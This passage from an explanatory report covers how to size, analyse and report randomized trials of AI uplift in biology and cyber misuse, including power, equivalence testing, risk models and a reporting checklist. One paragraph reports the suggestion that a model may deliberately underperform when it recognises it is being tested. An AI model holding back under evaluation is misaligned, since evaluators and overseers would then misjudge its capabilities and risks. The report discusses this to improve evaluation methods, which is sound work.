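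Recent guidance calls for larger trials to reduce either false positives or missed effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% threshold but want 95% power, because missing a dangerous effect could do far more harm than a false alarm. They also warn that strict corrections for multiple comparisons can hide real risks, and ask researchers to publish both the corrected and uncorrected p-values.

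| What the trial should detect | Significance threshold | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-point gain, from 45% to 55% | 5% | 80% | 390 |
| The same gain | 5% | 95% | 640 |
| The same gain | 0.5% | 80% | 660 |
| The same gain | 0.5% | 95% | 980 |
| 5-point gain, from 45% to 50% | 5% | 80% | 1,560 |

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because a strict significance threshold guards against wrongly concluding that AI helps, while high power guards against wrongly concluding that it doesn't. A trial that might support either conclusion needs both, which means nearly 1,000 people per group to detect a 10-point gain.

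Few trials have close to enough participants to detect modest uplift reliably. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of AI assistance in biology, computer security and other fields. The median trial had 110 participants. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 45% to 55%.

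Money is one obstacle. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems and helped run the laboratory trial with 153 novices, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million. At the same cost per person, two groups of 390 would cost nearly $10 million, but the total would probably be lower because METR says most of the costs were fixed. METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

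Researchers can get more information from fewer participants by recording partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did with 22 intermediate steps. They can also use a small trial to observe how people use a model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* takes this descriptive approach, and no formula gives the right number of participants for it.

### What "no significant difference" allows

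In the invented trial, adding AI to the tuned tools raised the success rate by 10 points, with a p-value of about 0.16. The best estimate is a gain of 10 points, and the data are as compatible with a gain of 20 points as with no gain, since both are equally far from the estimate. Reporting this result as "no significant difference" could mislead, because a reader might reasonably take it to mean that the AI provided no uplift.

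A better way to report such a result is to give the largest effect the data allow, which is the upper end of the interval. Here that is a gain of about 24 points for attackers who use AI with the tools, and 9 points for those who replace the tools with AI. If the evaluator had decided beforehand that a gain of 10 points would be worrying, the trial would rule out a worrying gain for attackers who switch from the tools to AI but not for those who use both.

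Equivalence testing formalises this, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend it whenever a result is not significant. The researcher tests whether the effect lies between two limits set in advance, rather than whether it differs from zero. For misuse, only the upper limit matters, because a model that makes attackers less effective does not add risk. The limit has to be set beforehand because an evaluator who has already seen an upper end of 24 points could announce that only gains above 25 are a concern.

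In the main result of the laboratory trial, four of 77 people completed the core sequence with AI and five of 76 without it, a ratio of 0.79. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI. By a rough calculation from the same counts, the largest plausible gain is about 7 percentage points. Both the relative and absolute figures are worth publishing, because readers may find one alarming and the other reassuring.

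Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, but they expected many more people to finish. Given the control group's completion rate, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, asks evaluators to make clear which effects an uplift experiment did and did not have enough power to detect.

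Readers can also misread a statistically significant result, because a very large trial could find a significant gain of only one point. Gupta and colleagues therefore required a gain to be statistically significant, to equal at least 10% of the scale's range, and to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. By this standard, the then-unreleased Amazon model they tested gave material uplift only in the radiological domain. After Amazon added safeguards, the team retested the model and it no longer met the criteria.

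Requiring uplift to be both large enough and statistically significant prevents overreaction to trivial effects, but a small trial could fail the test just because it was small. In the invented trial, the gain from adding AI to the tuned tools would meet a 10-point cut-off but is not statistically significant. Calling this result "no material uplift" would repeat the mistake of calling it "no uplift", so "not established" would be more accurate.

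An interval around an uplift estimate covers only chance variation between participants. It doesn't account for poor use of the model, which METR thinks may lead trials to underestimate real-world effects. It also doesn't account for other ways of reaching the same goal. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on pathways nobody studied.

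A model may also underperform in an uplift trial if it recognises the trial, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). The paper suggests this as a possible reason for the dip in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 results, though chance or the changed schedule could also explain it. Adding participants would fix none of these problems, since if a model was holding back, a bigger trial would only measure its reduced performance more precisely.

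Null results also go out of date. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, re-examined the laboratory trial's transcripts. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* reported that the 2025 models had often given incorrect advice and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Repeating the trial with current models might produce a different result, though better advice would not guarantee better laboratory work.

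### From success rates to risk

A gain of 10 points on a test task doesn't say how much more harm to expect. That also depends on how many people try, how often they try, whether they can complete the remaining steps, and how much damage each success does:

expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × P(tested task) × P(remaining steps) × harm per success

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people each make one attempt a year, and 1% of those who complete the tested task also complete the remaining steps needed to cause harm. With the tuned tools alone, 45% complete the task, which leads to 4.5 harmful successes a year. Adding AI raises the completion rate to 55% and harmful successes to 5.5 a year. If only 1 in 10,000 of those who completed the task also completed the remaining steps, the same 10-percentage-point gain would add one harmful success every hundred years.

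AI may affect the other factors more than the one the trial measured. If easier access to help doubled the number of people who tried, the 5.5 successes would become 11, and most of the increase would not come from the 10 points. For this reason, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three kinds of uplift: attacks may succeed more often, attackers may launch more of them, or attackers may target larger and better-defended victims. A success rate on a fixed task measures only the first.

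Most of these factors have to come from judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate the risk from attackers who use little or no AI, then estimate how AI changes each factor. The experts give ranges to reflect their uncertainty, and a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and calculates the total, which produces a spread of possible risks. The method doesn't make the estimates accurate, but it makes the assumptions visible, so a critic can replace one and see what changes.

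The laboratory trial gives some idea of how accurate such forecasts are. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict its results. The virologists' median forecast was that 30% of novices would finish the core sequence without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, predicted 8% and 16%. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it, so the virologists were much further off, although there were only 17 of them.

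Parry and colleagues also asked how a larger effect would change the danger. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. The risk rose less than the success rate partly because the definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which novices with chatbots would do little to change. The forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates in the first survey running from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

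An average can also hide the harms that matter most. Suppose 99% of successful attacks cause $10,000 of damage and 1% cause $100 million. The average is about $1 million, which is far from the damage any single attack causes. If AI raised the share of $100 million attacks from 1% to 2%, the expected damage would nearly double even if the success rate stayed the same. A trial would be unlikely to detect this, because so few participants would reach that level.

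The same problem arises with people. If AI did nothing for 95% of participants but raised the success rate of the other 5% from 10% to 90%, the average gain would be only 4 percentage points. If those 5% were also the most likely to attack, the average would greatly understate the danger. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to name the subgroups they will examine before the trial starts, and warns that comparing effects between subgroups takes about four times as many people as measuring the main effect. Testing a few especially capable people separately would need fewer participants, but it could show only what gains are possible, not how common they are.

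### A reporting checklist

Most of the confusion in the password studies and misuse trials came from details that would fit in a short table. Evaluators could publish the following details with any claim about uplift.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The baseline, its settings and who tuned it | Hashcat guessed 2% of one set of passwords with Best64 and 30% with expert rules |
| The budget on each side, in guesses, hours or money | PassGAN made about 20 times as many guesses as Best64 in 2019 |
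| The denominator, including who or what was left out | PassGAN's score in 2017 was 46.9% or 17.3%, depending on which passwords counted |
| Elicitation: training, prompts, software and practice with the AI | In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture |
| The number of successes in every group, with an interval for the difference | Only nine people completed the laboratory trial's core sequence |
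| The exact model, its version and the dates of the test | The 2025 models gave worse laboratory advice than those of 2026 |
| Conditions that made the task easier or harder | The Zero Energy models had no safeguards and more initial access than planned |
| Which part of the real task the test covered | A password guesser is no use for offline guessing until someone has obtained the hashes |

In trials with people, the denominator should normally be everyone assigned to a group, including those who dropped out. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but the people who stay may differ from those who leave. If struggling participants gave up more often in the AI group, counting only those who stayed would make the AI look better than it was. Results for participants who attended regularly are worth reporting as a second figure.

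A model's name may not be enough to identify the version tested. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing many more requests while the researcher's team was still designing its experiment, although the model's name had not changed. A trial that lasts months needs a fixed version from the developer, or at least a record of when the model changed.

Some details must stay private because they could help attackers or reveal company secrets. But another researcher complained that company reports often don't show whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the test was a multiple-choice exam or a long planning exercise. Publishing a time limit or a group size would rarely help anyone build a weapon. For more sensitive material, Paskov and colleagues describe varying the amount of detail by reader, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers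 for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes reporting tiers for biology tests.

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a useful test for the wording of a claim. The claim should state who did which task, what AI access they had, what the comparison was, how much their results changed (with an interval), and how long the study lasted. It should also say where more evidence is needed. A claim that can't be put in this form probably goes beyond what the study found.

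Applied to the invented trial, this test rules out the sentence "AI doubles attackers' success". The participants were not attackers, and the ratio of 2 applies only to people who would otherwise have used a search engine. The data support a longer version:

In an eight-hour test, 40 of 100 people with the AI completed a stand-in task, compared with 20 of 100 who could only search the web. That is a gain of 20 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 32). Of 100 people with tuned conventional tools and no AI, 45 succeeded.

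"The AI provides no uplift over existing tools" makes the opposite mistake. It treats an uncertain result as a zero and ignores people who would use the AI and the tools together. A supportable version would be:

> Successes rose from 45 in 100 with tuned conventional tools to 55 in 100 with the AI added, a gain of 10 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 24). The trial was too small to establish whether the AI helps people who already have these tools, and a gain of as much as 24 points remains plausible.
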